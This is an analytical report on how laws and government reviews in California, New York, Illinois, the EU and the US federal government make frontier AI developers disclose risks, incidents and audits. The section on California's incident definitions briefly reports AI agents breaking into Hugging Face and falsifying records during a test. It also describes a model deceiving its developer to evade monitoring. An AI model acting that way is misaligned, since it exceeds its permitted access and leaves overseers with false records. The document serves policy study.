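An employee can often report a danger without revealing how the technology works. Suppose the company tells the public that its safety filter misses one dangerous request in a thousand, but an internal test found that it misses one in fifty. The employee could give California's attorney general both figures, the date of the test and the name of the results file. The attorney general can then ask the company for the file. The report doesn't need to include the filter's code, its settings or the prompts that defeated it.

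This report would be easier to protect than a general warning. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and LawAI concludes that any employee, covered or not, may report a violation to the government. If the false figure concerned such a risk, the employee wouldn't have to prove that a disaster was likely.

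Sometimes the evidence an employee wants to report is itself a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection may not cover reports of a danger that is still legal, so the employee would then be safer describing the danger without taking the technical files. A lawyer can help decide which details to include before anything leaves the company.

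## Laws and government reviews, and what they let providers withhold

Disclosure laws require companies to report information themselves, rather than relying on a whistleblower to come forward. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the largest AI developers, and the EU has its own. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary reviews.

These rules are mostly about catastrophes. They give almost no help to a customer who wants to know which model answered or whether a token count is right. That customer has to rely on general laws against deceiving consumers. The state laws apply only to companies that train models, so a company that just hosts or resells other people's models has no duties under them.

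### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer has to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, limits them, secures its unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outsiders were involved, which it can do in a system card. The law sets no standard for what a developer must promise in its framework, but the state can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it, so developers have a reason to promise little.

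Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is an improvement on METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where readers got one reason for all the redactions. Trade secrets and security risks are equally valid grounds, but a developer that explains its redactions properly will show which of the two it is relying on.

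It is less clear who would check the explanation. SB 53 doesn't expressly give officials a right to read the unredacted text on request. The attorney general could probably get it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't get any of these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor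 a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no reported injuries, so whether California would have required a report probably depends on the deception clause. The agents had falsified some records, but they did so during a test, and lawyers could dispute what that test was designed to provoke.

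Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. For a provider with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's sales.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies most of California's definitions, its list of public documents and its grounds for redaction.

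The main difference is how quickly a developer must report an incident. It has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and so has long experience reading companies' confidential records. Large developers pay for the office. They must also file a statement naming their main owners or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

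The office can write its own rules and may consider requiring more reports or publications, including information after an incident. It could therefore make more information public without a new law.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. As in California, a developer must describe its use of outside assessors but doesn't have to let anyone check that its published documents are true.

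### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, enacting what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this requirement with the laws in California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later.

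Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the full versions of redacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict notes and copies.

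The audit mainly tests whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The required audit also covers only the part of the law on frameworks and public reports, so the auditor doesn't strictly have to check whether the company reported its incidents to the state on time. The company also chooses its auditor, so it can pick a more agreeable one the following year.

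Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Readers therefore get some of what they need to judge a clean result, and don't have to rely on a private contract for it.

Even when state officials ask for the report, the company can redact it on the usual grounds, including trade secrets. The attorney general of Illinois could end up in much the same position as Liam Byrne, the British MP whose request for METR's full assessment Anthropic refused. The law lets a company require its auditor to read sensitive material on site, and it could have applied the same precaution to officials instead of allowing redactions.

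Other states are preparing to regulate AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia measure that directs a state commission to recommend how to license auditors. It also lists two California bills among the year's new laws. SB 813 would convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 would create a register of auditors and bar anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Registration should keep out incompetent firms, but if the state defined an audit broadly, the requirement could also stop researchers from testing a service without the provider's permission.

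### What the EU's AI Office can see

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, give technical information to businesses that build on their models, and keep documentation that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when more than 10^25 operations were used to train a model, a tenth of the American threshold.

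Article 78 of the EU AI Act, on confidentiality, lets officials request only the data they strictly need. They must protect trade secrets and source code, and delete the data when they no longer need it. Illinois lets a company withhold a trade secret from the state, whereas in the EU the company generally has to hand it over.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a report on the risks of each new model with systemic risk. They also agree to have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so a company that doesn't want outside evaluators could probably sometimes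 use the second exception.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California has a firmer requirement to publish a summary for each new frontier model.

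The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the provider with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

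### A federal review with unpublished rules

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

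Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government accepts limits on how it uses and discloses what it learns. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official told the news site Semafor that they met the 1 August deadline. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

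On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and let the large companies shape their own regulation. They also argued that Congress needed the framework because it was working on laws on the same subject.

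The letter is persuasive about the rules but less so about the government's power. It warns that the review could let officials deny the public access to a model, but the order creates no such legal power. A company that hopes for government contracts might still find it hard to refuse a request for delay, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether a model had been delayed for this reason.

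The four questions about secrets support the letter's distinction between the framework and its sensitive parts. Publishing the NSA's test questions would show foreign hackers which abilities worry the agency. An attacker would gain very little from knowing how long a review lasts, who takes part or what happens when a model does badly. The government could have published those rules in August and kept the tests classified.

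### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The administration also reached a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell cloud access to many other companies' models, aren't part of it.

The accord set no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

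A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, so it may not have to change much.

A week after its letter to Trump, ARI (2026) joined other groups in telling the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and for government rather than the companies to set the safety standards.

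The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its audits would go much deeper than those in Illinois. Twice a year, an auditor with a federal licence would judge whether a large developer had followed its own framework and whether its safeguards were good enough. The auditor would get access to staff and systems, and the report would have to describe any important limit on that access. If new information made an earlier finding invalid, the auditor would have seven days to say so, which would partly address the worry that audit findings go out of date.

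"Good enough" would mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to estimate both, and there is no settled method for either.

The audit reports would go to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, who could also demand the unredacted versions. The draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. The penalty would be up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that hired its auditor 30 days late could owe $30 million.

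The secrecy could weaken the audits. Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accounting firms, which depend on their reputations, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. A bad AI auditor wouldn't lose its reputation so easily if the public never saw its reports. The draft would also protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. The main deterrent to bad auditing would therefore have to be the threat of losing the licence.

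Pillsbury (2026) notes that the draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws. If the Illinois law were among them, officials would get a more thorough audit, but the public would lose its redacted copy. The groups that wrote to the Senate opposed a similar trade when they asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, though here the federal audit is the stronger of the two.

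On 23 July, Obernolte and the Republican Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. According to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), it has five original cosponsors, including Trahan, and would set national rules for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. OpenAI supports the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Like the whistleblower bills, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

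### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What they disclose, and to whom | Who checks | What they may withhold | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Public: framework, model reports. State: incidents within 15 days, summaries of internal risks | State officials; no required audit | From public documents: trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
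| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, for models developed or used in the state | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also main owners | A state office; no required audit | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | The same as California | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | A yearly outside auditor; state officials | As in California, and from the state's copy of the audit too | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
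| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models; more duties above 10^25 operations | Public: training summary, some risk summaries. AI Office: documentation, model reports, incidents | The AI Office; external evaluators, with exceptions | From the public: commercial secrets and details of safeguards | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers who volunteer | Government: access to the model before release | The NSA and other agencies | Anything, since taking part is voluntary | None |
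| White House accord | Six signatories | Public: a timetable for safety controls | An auditor hired by each company; a board committee | The audit findings, since no deadline covers publication | None |
| Great American AI Act, a draft | As in California, but revenue must exceed $50 million | Public: framework, model reports. Federal director: incidents, audit reports | Licensed auditors, twice a year | From public documents: much as in California | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

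### What companies publish now

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose. For the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earned a point for each question that its disclosures answered well enough. The researchers gathered the information themselves for companies that chose not to submit it.

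The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The researchers had changed many of the questions since 2024, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean companies had become much more secretive. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

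A high score shows that a company answered the questions, but the index doesn't test whether the answers are true or the model is safe. IBM's models are less capable than the leading ones, so IBM has less to lose from describing them. Even so, its score suggests that a company can disclose most of this information and stay in business. Figures on how many people use a model, and for what, would help a competitor a little but would hardly help an attacker.

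The scores predate SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers, which may have improved disclosure since. But the laws require companies to disclose only some of what the index measures. A company could meet every Californian requirement without disclosing how much electricity its training used or who labelled its data.

### A stolen model in California and Brussels

Suppose a large Californian provider discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model, but nobody has been hurt. The provider also sells in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice.

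In California, the provider doesn't have to report the theft because it hasn't led to death or injury. In the EU, the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, so the AI Office should know by 6 March. Article 78 requires the office to protect what it learns. Neither set of rules requires the provider to tell the public at this stage. The federal draft, which counts any unauthorised access to weights as an incident, would have required a confidential report by 16 March.

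On 22 April the provider learns that criminals have used the stolen copy to shut down a Belgian hospital's computers, and that a patient has died as a result. The theft now meets California's definition, so the provider must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 7 May. If further deaths look imminent, it must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the Code, the provider has ten days to report a death, so the European deadline is 2 May. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure would bring that deadline forward to 24 April. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

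Belgians would hear about the hospital on the news, but they might not hear about the model. California's yearly report covering the incident would be due to the legislature and the governor around 1 January 2028, ten months after the theft. It would probably mention a death involving stolen weights without naming the provider. The EU rules set no date for telling the public. The provider might have to publish a revised summary of its risks if that was necessary to reduce them, and the Commission might announce a fine.

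The provider can legally decline to comment in March. If it instead told a journalist that nobody had ever stolen its weights, it would probably be making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.

Some early secrecy would be reasonable, because the provider needs time to find out how the intruder got in and whether they still have access. But the thief already has the weights, and after a few weeks silence would mostly protect the provider's reputation. Hospitals could have strengthened their defences in March if they had known that somebody was running a powerful model without its safeguards. California could require a short public notice of any theft of weights within, say, 30 days, with no details of the method. Attackers would learn little from it except that a copy exists.

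### The case for a confidential reviewer, and the case for the public

A government reviewer can see information that no company should publish. The NSA can compare a model's hacking ability with what it knows about foreign attackers, and the AI Office can read a full risk report, including its trade secrets. Companies may also report incidents more frankly if the reports won't be made public. A reviewer who receives reports from several companies could notice that the same attack had hit all of them, while each company believed it was the only victim.

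Suppose a fifth of companies' safety claims are misleading, and a good reviewer catches three-quarters of these and gets them corrected. The share of misleading claims would fall from 20% to 5% without the public having to read anything.

But the public couldn't tell this reviewer from one who caught nothing, because both would work confidentially. People would have to trust the government as well as the company, and believe that the reviewer was competent, had enough staff and was willing to upset an important company. California's incident reports go to an agency that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. It may hire excellent AI specialists, but outsiders will struggle to judge their work from anonymised totals.

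Governments also have their own interests. The US government buys AI systems and wants to stay ahead of China, so it may be reluctant to delay a useful model or embarrass its developer. All three state laws exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

When evidence is published, people don't have to rely on one reviewer's judgement. Customers can use it to decide whether to change provider, a rival's engineers can spot a bad test, and journalists can compare this year's promises with last year's. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey was useful to others partly because METR could publish it. But companies write public reports for the audience they expect, so a report that competitors, lawyers and investors will read may be accurate and still contain very little.

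Confidential review therefore suits information that there are strong security reasons to keep secret, such as classified tests, but it is a poor substitute for publishing a framework or the number of incidents. A reviewer that has to work in private can still publish its rules and a summary of its results, such as how many models it examined, how often it asked for changes and how often a company refused. A legislative committee or an inspector general could check a sample of the files. If the summary showed that an agency had reviewed 12 models in a year and never asked for a change, the models might all have been safe, but people would know to ask whether they were.
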